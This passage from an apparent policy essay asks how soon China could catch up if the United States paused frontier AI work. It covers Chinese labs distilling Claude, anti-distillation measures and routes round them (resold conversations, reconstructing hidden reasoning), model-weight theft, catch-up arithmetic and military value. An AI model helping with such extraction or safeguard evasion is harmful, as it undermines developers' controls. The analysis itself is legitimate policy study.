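According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators attached the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then trained several of its Qwen models on the results. Over ten days, Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' queries to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Some of the companies also used Claude as a research assistant. Alibaba had it help build training infrastructure and investigate new model designs, help that would not show up as copied data.

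Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert about the same practice. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) says the alert named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had systematically mined American models since 2024, including Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

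All the exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. SCSP, an American think tank that is also alarmed by the practice, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts in Anthropic's earlier disclosures. The tenfold growth since February may partly reflect better detection.

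### Denials, and the argument that everyone does it

Ahmed reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress comes from distillation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times disputed Anthropic's claims in June, after the company first accused Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a widely adopted technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was one of the seven companies that Anthropic accused in September.

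Tian is right that distillation is ordinary. American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the method legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading American companies founded, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The dispute is therefore about permission, but the effect of a pause depends much more on how far Chinese models rely on American outputs, authorised or not.

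The sceptics have a stronger case on how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits are very uneven. A laboratory with no training process for some skill can improve enormously by copying the leader. But most distillation, in this account, is the more mundane work of using a model to tidy and refine existing data, which several models can do, though one is usually best.

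Nobody outside the companies can determine by experiment how much copied data helps Chinese models. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores can't settle the question either. Chinese models do better at coding and science than at abstract puzzles, but this could be because coding and science skills are easier to copy or because Chinese companies concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

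The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of copying and release explains the steady lag since early 2025 better than independent invention does. Epoch AI offers another explanation, which is that the compute gap has not changed much either. CNAS's best argument is that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would hardly go to such trouble to copy if it did not help them. That makes a real benefit likely, but does not show whether copying shortens the lag by two months or seven.

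### Countermeasures and their measured effect

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, scan for suspicious requests, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. They have also moved to close a loophole, found in August, that exposed the hidden reasoning. Anthropic charges for requests even when Claude detects distillation and refuses, so that failed attempts cost money.

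Anthropic and OpenAI report that their measures against distillation have had large effects. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90 to 99% less data, and it expects to give up perhaps 5 to 7% of its revenue because of the measures. OpenAI says testers posing as attackers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. These figures measure how much data gets out, but Chinese laboratories may already have collected enough for their next models.

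Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the safeguards. Chinese resellers known as transfer stations give customers access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell the resulting conversations as training data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade in conversations harder to stop than direct attacks. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions.

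Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a programmer uses Claude to edit files and run tests, most of those actions happen on the programmer's own computer, where they can be recorded. A Chinese company can test the recorded code automatically, keep what works and train on it without seeing Claude's hidden reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies have relied on American models most for coding. Coding is also the most important skill for automated AI research and for hacking.

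### Other ways to follow the leader

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation". In cycling, drafting means riding close behind another cyclist to save energy. Following has advantages even for a company that never copies another model's outputs. Published papers describe promising methods, and researchers change jobs and talk to one another. A follower that knows something works can also decide better where to direct its effort. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, sometimes with far less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

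Training material also gets cheaper with time. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces and marked exercises in which a model practises. Suppliers often sell the same products more widely and far more cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following the leaders is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months IFP attributes to distillation, but doesn't estimate how much more.

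Theft could matter more than all of these slower channels, because a single successful theft could erase the lead. A thief who copied a model's parameters would have the whole model at once and would need only enough chips to run it. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal parameters and that AI companies can't prevent it. No commercial AI data centre comes close to the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND.

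### Can Chinese laboratories keep up by themselves?

Those who think Chinese progress is mainly homegrown point to the quality of Chinese research. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, and more of those educated in China are staying to work there. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in efficiency research. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used to train OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

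In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI examined whether such savings can make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute. It considered three ways of doing so. A saving helps close the gap only if it benefits the laboratory with less compute more than its rival.

The first is to invent better methods faster. A shortage of compute encourages efficient engineering, but testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions help larger models more. American companies can also pay more, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI concludes that the richer laboratories are, if anything, more likely to find the next big improvement.

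The second way Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier is by reproducing what others have invented. However, ideas flow in both directions, since American companies also read Chinese papers. A follower also needs perhaps three months for its own training run, during which the leader continues to advance.

The third way to stay close to the frontier is to learn from the leader's models. Epoch AI finds this the most convincing explanation of how Chinese companies keep up, and guesses that it lets them get several times more out of their compute, though probably not ten times more. That fits IFP's estimate of four times, but both estimates rely on the same R1 experiments.

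Only the first way can take a follower past the leader. Epoch AI thinks a laboratory with a tenth of the compute probably can't keep up fully, but does not rule out a breakthrough. It also expects American companies to gain from running more AI researchers on their larger stock of chips, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

In July Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, he reasoned that distillation would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the leader, and that it would be difficult to truly surpass the leader that way. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. His admission is one of the few direct signs of what happens when a large Chinese laboratory gives up distillation,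 and it suggests that distillation does help laboratories keep up. ByteDance can withstand falling behind because it has other income, which start-ups such as Moonshot lack.

### Tighter rules on rented chips

Chinese companies' largest source of American compute is data centres that lend them computing power. According to Ahmed, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on this lending by late November 2026.

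Ahmed also cites reports that Z.ai had delayed releases because it lacked advanced chips, while data centres in Asia had idle capacity. The lag behind the frontier can grow more when releases are further apart.

If each major model from a Chinese company arrived five months behind the American frontier, as Kimi K3 did on Epoch's index, and the company released one every six months, its lag would grow to 11 months just before each new release. With a year between releases, the lag would reach 17 months, and probably more, because a company short of chips would struggle to stay within five months of the frontier at each release. Releases from other Chinese companies would fill some of these gaps. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

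Fewer chips also make distillation less useful, because they limit laboratories to smaller models, which can gain less from a large model's outputs. The effects of the two restrictions therefore overlap, and adding up the months by which each is supposed to delay China would overstate the total. The restrictions also took effect within a few months of each other, so if the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to lost chips and how much to lost access to American models.

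## If the United States paused alone, how soon would China catch up?

If American companies paused alone, Chinese laboratories would probably need longer to catch up than the roughly half a year by which they now trail. They move fast partly because they can follow American laboratories, and this would help them less as they closed the gap. Catching up would plausibly take between about six months and a year, and about nine months best fits what analysts know about China's compute.

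### The arithmetic of catching up

Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, splits a follower's progress into two parts. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount, a, from its own research. It also closes a share, δ, of the remaining gap, G, through diffusion, which is the flow of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion therefore adds most when the leader is far ahead.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG. Closing a small slice of it, dG, therefore takes dG/(a + δG) months, and adding up all the slices gives the catch-up time:

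T* = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Suppose the leader is six units ahead, where a unit is what it adds in a month at full speed. The follower has kept pace, so it also gains one unit a month. If 0.2 of that comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, δ is 0.8 divided by 6, or about 13% a month, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months. The follower covers the first three units in under four months. The other three take more than eight, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, and its own research is slow.

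A follower that initially gets 0.5 units of progress a month from its own research and 0.5 from diffusion catches up in about eight months. A follower that gets a steady one unit a month from its own research, with no diffusion, catches up in six. A six-month lead allows a pause of exactly six months only in the second case.

This doesn't mean that copying is good for the leader, because the example holds the follower's total speed fixed. Less copying therefore means that the follower does more research of its own. If its own research stayed at 0.2 units a month and all diffusion stopped, the follower would need 30 months to cover the six units.

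### Where the figure of 12 months comes from

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months in the main scenario. Both figures are based on the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August. The group, which favours pacing, put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It presents these figures as judgements.

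Gan then worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make a six-month lead last 12 months. Diffusion would have to supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share, and because Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's 12-month estimate, the paper can't confirm that estimate. The share also depends heavily on the size of the lead. In the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months, but only 58% if it is eight.

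Others who make the same argument have no better measurement. mtslive's *America First* suggests that the United States might slow the whole world's progress by slowing down alone, but its author calls the essay speculation without much empirical grounding and would like to know how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

Compute estimates offer a partial check. Gan points out that the follower in the main scenario does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. Leading Chinese laboratories have about a sixteenth (6%) of the compute of their American counterparts, or a tenth on IFP's August figure. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, so a sixteenth of the compute should give a quarter of the speed. Gan also ran the model with the same six-month lead but with followers that do more of their own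 research.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 |

A quarter of the American speed is close to the 27% row, which suggests that China would catch up in a little over nine months. With a tenth of the compute, it would take about eight and a half months. Both estimates assume that Chinese engineers get as much out of each chip as American engineers do. If they get less, the true figure is closer to 12 months.

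ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones if they could not follow them. At their present pace, they would then need 13 to 14 months to reach today's American level. That is a rough upper limit, because Chinese laboratories are actually closer than that and could keep learning from existing American models during a pause, so they should catch up sooner.

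### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down can keep its lead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research alone. Diffusion of the leader's advances can't put the follower ahead, because it ends once the follower catches up.

In the example where the follower's own research adds 0.2 units a month, the leader could slow to a fifth of its full speed and never lose the lead. At half speed, the leader would add half a unit a month, and its lead would shrink from six units towards 2.25, the gap at which the follower's research and diffusion together add the same amount. If the leader slowed to a tenth of its full speed, the follower would overtake it after about 16 months.

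A country that spent some years at half speed could still be ahead but have less time to stop completely before its rival caught up. With a gap of 2.25 units, it could stop for about seven months instead of 12.

Gan's full model expresses the threshold as a share of the leading company's compute. It covers a future period that begins when AI can do all the work of software engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading company spends half its compute on capabilities research and finishes this period in 18 months. It keeps its lead if it spends at least 0.86% of its compute on that research. If it spends 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

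The threshold is this low because Gan's follower does so little research of its own. If Chinese research ran at 27% of the American speed, the same formula would give a threshold of about 3.6% of compute. At 42%, the threshold would be almost 9%. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability. That split would preserve the American lead if Chinese research ran at 27% of the American speed, but not if it ran at 42%.

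### American limits that raise the global risk

Gan also estimates the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure of AI or a loss of control over it. These estimates start from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that the probability is 75% if the leader goes through the whole period at full speed. Because the percentages depend on that judgement, they are useful mainly for comparing policies. In every case below, China races at full speed.

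| American policy | Global risk | Part arising in the United States | Part arising in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Only older models may help with AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 12-month pause, compute moved to safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |

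A ceiling that makes American companies slow down whenever the monthly risk reaches a limit has a surprising effect. It would reduce the overall risk from 75% to 65% if China did not exist, but raises it from 80% to 97% when China is racing. Most of the danger comes late in the period, when models are most capable, so the ceiling slows American companies most at that stage. They then spend many months at a dangerous level while a less careful Chinese programme catches up. A rule that lets only older models help with AI research has a similar effect. A limit on compute works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period.

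The AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling because it would put most of the delay late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can help most with safety research. That late delay is also why the ceiling fails in Gan's model. But the Project's version would let regulators relax the ceiling if China sped up, whereas Gan's stays fixed whatever China does. The 97% figure is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed ceiling than against one that regulators can adjust.

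All these results also assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, for example because it uses its AI to defend the world against the other country's. If China's programme carries on to the end, the 12-month pause with safety research leaves a risk of 94%, compared with 99% when both countries race. The pause helps much less in that case because it does not reduce the risk from China's programme.

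### Limits on research and delays in release

ChinaTalk's December analysis considers two kinds of restraint that its author thinks could be effective and politically possible. One is to limit what goes into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. The other is to delay releases.

ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose a good part of its lead if it limited research, but probably not all. Each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up half its compute loses much less than half its capability. IFP's estimates imply that each doubling of compute is worth about three and a quarter months, so halving American research compute would set the United States back by roughly that long.

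Deeper cuts are more dangerous. Going from 50% of compute to 5%, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would give up more than three doublings, or nearly 11 months. That is more than the present lead, but less than the roughly 13 months the United States would have if nobody copied its models. The actual loss should be smaller, since there is less to copy as the gap narrows. In Gan's simulation of the 5% limit, the United States stays ahead throughout, but the time China would need to catch up falls from 12 months to four and a half at the lowest point.

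A release delay works differently, because rivals can't train on a model they can't use. ChinaTalk gives the example of Chinese laboratories that gain six months from following the United States. If American companies hold back their models for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories lose about six months of new models to learn from.

Gan doesn't simulate a release delay, but the worked example extends easily to one. Suppose the follower can learn only from released models, and the leader starts holding each new model for six months before releasing it. For those first six months, the follower sees no progress from the leader. The gap between released models shrinks from six units to about two, and China would appear to have almost caught up. Meanwhile, the leader has added six units in private, so its true lead has grown to nearly eight. When releases resume, the public gap gradually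 returns to six units and the true gap approaches 12.

Delaying releases would cost American companies some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. But Amodei mainly wants pacing to give safety researchers more time before more capable models exist inside the companies, and a release delay would not do that. ChinaTalk notes that a government could combine a release delay with limits on research. The delay would then win back some of the lead lost to those limits.

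If companies instead use all their chips to serve customers during a pause, as the AI Futures Project suggests for a quick emergency measure, their best released models remain open to copying for as long as the pause lasts.

### Could China find its own way?

The formula treats the follower's own research as fixed, but Chinese laboratories would respond to an American pause. They could move staff and chips from copying to original work, and some say they already have. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from architectural changes, not distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that people linked to Moonshot extracted material from their models, so the company's account is hard to accept in full. But new architecture and copied data can both improve a model, and only the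 architecture would keep improving during a pause.

Beijing could also pool the country's chips. An earlier analysis by the AI Futures Project estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, while Google had about 15%, roughly as much as the whole of China. China's chips are spread over many companies and uses, but if the government concentrated them in one project, that project might rival the largest American company. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything. This is close to a worst case for the United States, since China would have to take chips away from nearly everything else.

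Qian argues that China's other supposed strengths would make little difference during a pause. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn it into useful compute without advanced chips and memory. Its researchers are excellent, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China also doesn't have a large store of private training data. Laboratories in both countries start from much the same internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese.

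If chips are the main constraint, the new American rule on rented compute matters more than any of these. Since 19 November, it has required a licence to supply foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. The six months in the title are a lead in compute, which does not translate directly into a lead in capability. At three and a quarter months per doubling of compute, losing that third would set China back by about two months.

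The rule may already be having an effect. VOA cites a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. But according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

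Gan's simulations suggest that even strong measures of this kind would lengthen a pause by only a few months.

| Change imposed on the follower | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 |

Diffusion has the largest effect here partly because Gan's follower depends on it heavily. If China does more of its own research than Gan assumes, chip restrictions matter more.

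### Leaks and theft

Delaying releases protects the US lead only if the unreleased models stay secret. Even then, research ideas would reach China through published papers and staff who change jobs, but this would weaken the effect of the delay only slowly.

The formula doesn't apply to theft, which closes the whole gap at once. The catch-up time would in effect be zero, and if the United States had paused, China would move ahead with its next improvement.

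The risk of theft is also a reason not to race. If American companies hurry to build superhuman AI before they can protect it, China could steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States might have a larger lead when it reached superhuman AI if it slowed down and spent the time on security. During a pause, a thief could take only the models that existed when it began, and companies would have months to prepare to protect whatever they built next. This argument depends on security improving quickly, because a pause without better security would only give spies more time to work.

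### Restarting

Companies could keep building data centres during a pause in training. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months however the companies use it. After a one-year pause, they would have four times as many chips, and research would go twice as fast.

This means a pause delays the United States by less than the length of the pause. In Gan's model, progress that would take 18 months at full speed without a pause takes only about 11 months after a one-year pause, so the United States would finish about five months later than if it had never paused. After a two-year pause, the same progress takes six and a half months. Companies might also prepare for the restart by generating training data during the pause, unless the rules prevented it.

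The same stock of chips makes the restart dangerous. The AI Futures Project compares idle compute to "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast burst of progress once a pause ended. The project considers this a bigger problem for long international pauses than for a domestic pause of a year or less. Even after a one-year pause, though, safety researchers would have to apply what they had learned while capability grew much faster than before.

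Compute might also grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Investors are paying for new data centres because they expect better models, and a pause could lead them to invest less. China would then keep adding chips at its usual rate while the United States added them more slowly than usual.

In response to the fear of losing the lead, the AI Futures Project says the United States could speed up again if China came close. But speeding up would take time. If the next large training run takes three months and China needs nine months to catch up, American companies would have to start the run within six months of pausing. They would also need to know how close China was, but published tests cover only the models that Chinese companies choose to release. A 12-month pause, the longest that keeps the American lead in Gan's main scenario, leaves no margin by the end.

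### If AI speeds up AI research

If progress keeps accelerating, as Amodei fears, a lead of the same number of months will mean a larger and larger gap in progress. In Gan's model, research at the end of the 18-month period is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute, and the second half of the progress takes only about three months. When the leader enters the period, a follower six months behind trails by about 6% of the total progress to be made over the 18 months. If the leader continued at full speed and the follower took the same path six months later, the gap would be about 70% when the leader finished.

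That is a serious reason to worry about losing even a few months, but it is unknown how fast automated research would go. IFP finds good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but says that people understand much less about how much it would accelerate capability.

A lead in models is also only one of the advantages that matter. RAND has modelled how one economy's temporary lead over a rival can become a lasting one, tracking the gaps between them in technology quality, adoption and hardware. A pause would let China close the gap in quality, but the United States could meanwhile keep its advantage in chips, which would help it regain the lead.

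In Gan's most extreme case, the United States pauses for three years while China continues. China passes the halted American models after 12 months, but the United States restarts with 64 times its original compute and reaches the end of the period first, in month 39.6. China is slow after it takes the lead in this scenario because it has nobody left to follow and does research at only 13% of the American speed.

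At 25% speed, which a sixteenth of the compute would suggest, China would finish in about month 38 by the same equations, just ahead of the United States. With a one-year pause, China might lead for a few months, but the United States would finish first by a much wider margin, in about month 23.

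## What is a lead of several months worth to national security?

If a pause shortened the United States' lead by six months, the harm would depend on what the country could have done with those months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent places a very high value on them. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, nothing else would matter and even the large American defence budget would fail to protect the country. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* suggests he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

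Bessent was describing China pulling away, which would be much worse for the United States than a shorter American lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. Those who value the lead most reply that AI research could accelerate until a few months' lead became permanent, or that a state could use a new capability before its rival had it.

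### Could a few months become a lasting advantage?

Strategists use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that lets one country dominate the others, perhaps for good. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea became popular in Washington after ChatGPT came out, along with the belief that human-level AI would arrive soon and suddenly. It also describes how companies seeking defence contracts and lighter regulation promoted the story of a race. Scale AI, for example, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and its chief executive later bought a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". The companies' interests are a good reason to check the argument, but they don't refute it.

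The argument depends on recursive self-improvement. Suppose two countries follow the same path some months apart, and the amount of useful work their AI can do doubles at a steady rate. The leader's AI can then do a fixed multiple of the work the follower's can.

| Time for AI output to double | Leader's advantage with a 6-month lead | With a 12-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
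| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |

A six-month lead is therefore worth more when progress is faster, though the follower still reaches every level exactly six months after the leader. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and shrinks if each takes longer.

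In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) expect doublings to slow down. They argue that self-improvement would give a durable lead only if its returns were exponential, and that so far each equal gain in capability has required several times as much compute as the one before. They also expect shortages of hardware and electricity to hold the leader back while the follower's systems start improving themselves too. The electricity argument is weaker than it looks, because chips limit China more than power does.

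Arbel and Tokson wrote in May, before Amodei reported that progress had sped up drastically over the summer. A few months of acceleration don't rule out progress leveling off later. If it doesn't level off, losing even a short lead could be very damaging, as Gan's model suggests.

### Using a capability before a rival has it

A lead can be valuable even if it never grows. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, cutting off China's access to rented chips and preventing distillation. In the paper's favourable scenario, American companies release models in 2028 that are as big an advance as Mythos Preview was, and China has no comparable models until 2029 or 2030.

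Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new ability to choose targets, find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms "in weeks, not years". A one-year lead would then give one side sole use of the capability for most of a year. Anthropic's main example is its model Mythos. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

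More capable systems might offer larger advantages. Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area, might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example, The Washington Times (2025) reports, was a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not launch one in return. Noahpinion, an economics blog, points out that hacking lacks the mutually assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers. The balance of power could shift sharply if the owner of the best model could hack everyone else, but cyberwarfare would matter less than it does now if AI helped defenders more than attackers.

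Nuclear weapons limit what a country could gain from such an advantage. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI would let one country destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a single strike. Nobody could test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks. A country with a secure nuclear deterrent would therefore be very hard to conquer, even for a rival with much better AI. The rival could still steal the country's secrets, damage its power grid or win a smaller war.

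A large lead could also be dangerous for the country that has it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. China might react that way to the overwhelming advantage that some Americans want.

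RAND has seen a milder version of this in exercises where participants played US government advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States instead prepare to withstand a rival's advances by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons. The better these preparations worked, the less harm losing a month of its lead would do to US security.

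### A contest without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson object to calling AI competition a race because it has no finish line. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering its competitor, destroying the competitor's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They think politicians who talk of winning should say whether they mean one of these. Anthropic also sees no finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage, but it still thinks a larger lead would help democracies set the rules.

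If the contest has no end, the value of a lead depends on how long each advantage lasts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises the belief that an extra month of speed is always worth more to national security than any reduction in risk through oversight. He argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for that, and cites a gap between American and Chinese models that fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This evidence is weak because it rests on Arena's ratings, which measure whose answers people prefer and are a poor guide to abilities such as hacking. Measured in time, China's lag has stayed at around half a year.

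A steady six-month lag supports part of each argument. China soon matches any particular American model, so no single capability stays exclusive for long. But by then American companies usually have a better model, so the United States has had some exclusive capability almost continuously since 2023. A pause would interrupt these new advantages. How much that matters depends on whether the government was using them.

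Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, which both require huge investment and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. They contrast these with AI models, which rivals can imitate or steal. The American advantage in compute is more like the lasting leads, since it depends on those same chipmaking machines. A pause in training would not by itself transfer that advantage to China.

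### Adoption and invention

Armed forces can't use a model's abilities until they have bought it, connected it to their data, trained people to work with it and made sure it is reliable. If each country's own developers supply its armed forces, the time for which the leader alone has a capability in service is:

months of exclusive use = lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

A six-month lead would give the United States six months of exclusive use if both countries fielded new capabilities equally quickly. If American forces took 18 months to field a capability and Chinese forces took nine, China would have it in service three months earlier, despite inventing it later. Anthropic's "weeks" is plausible for hacking, much of which the model does itself. A missile or aircraft designed with AI would still take years to build and test, so a few months' difference in models would matter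 much less.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rose more by spreading broadly useful technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century because it had many engineers who could put new machinery to use, although Germany led in important inventions, such as those in chemistry. These changes took decades, so they are a better guide to long-term economic power than to a cyberattack that a state could launch within weeks.

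China's strategy relies heavily on putting AI to use. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming for AGI. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan to accept weaker models for about ten years while building AI into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than the United States does. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI more quickly and selling it cheaply around the world.

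The openness of many Chinese models may help China. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford University defines a lead as the tasks that people can do with one country's models but not the other's. By that definition both countries have a lead, because many Chinese models will run on a user's own machines without the developer's permission. That matters to any army that does not want to depend on a foreign company's servers.

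Adoption also takes compute, where the United States has an advantage. Heim compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on how many chips a country has to run them. With ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many. It would keep this advantage during a pause in training and could use the time to put existing models into service. If slow adoption is its main weakness, a year spent on adoption might add more to its military strength than a year spent improving models. However, China could also spend the year on adoption, and it would still be improving its models.

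### What the wars of 2026 add

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest test so far. American forces used Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon started the Maven programme in 2017, so this speed came after years of work.

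One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir saw no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

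The use of Maven in the war with Iran shows that a large military can already use AI on a large scale, which is evidence against the view that adoption always takes too long for a lead to matter. But if old records caused the disaster at Minab, a model six months more advanced might have made the same mistake from them. And because Iran had no comparable system, the war provides little evidence of what a six-month lead would be worth against China.

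Evidence about China's forces is more limited. Anthropic says they are buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking, but a purchase doesn't show that a system works in combat. Arbel and Tokson note that both sides in Ukraine use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The software on such drones has to run on small onboard chips, so they depend less on the newest frontier model than on cheap production and constant testing.

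The American government is already pushing the military to adopt AI faster. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the use of AI in various military systems and said that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. Arbel and Tokson fear that this attitude will lead commanders to delegate too much to AI. If they do, a reliable older model could be worth more to an army than a stronger one that its staff don't understand.

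### How large a lead would be enough?

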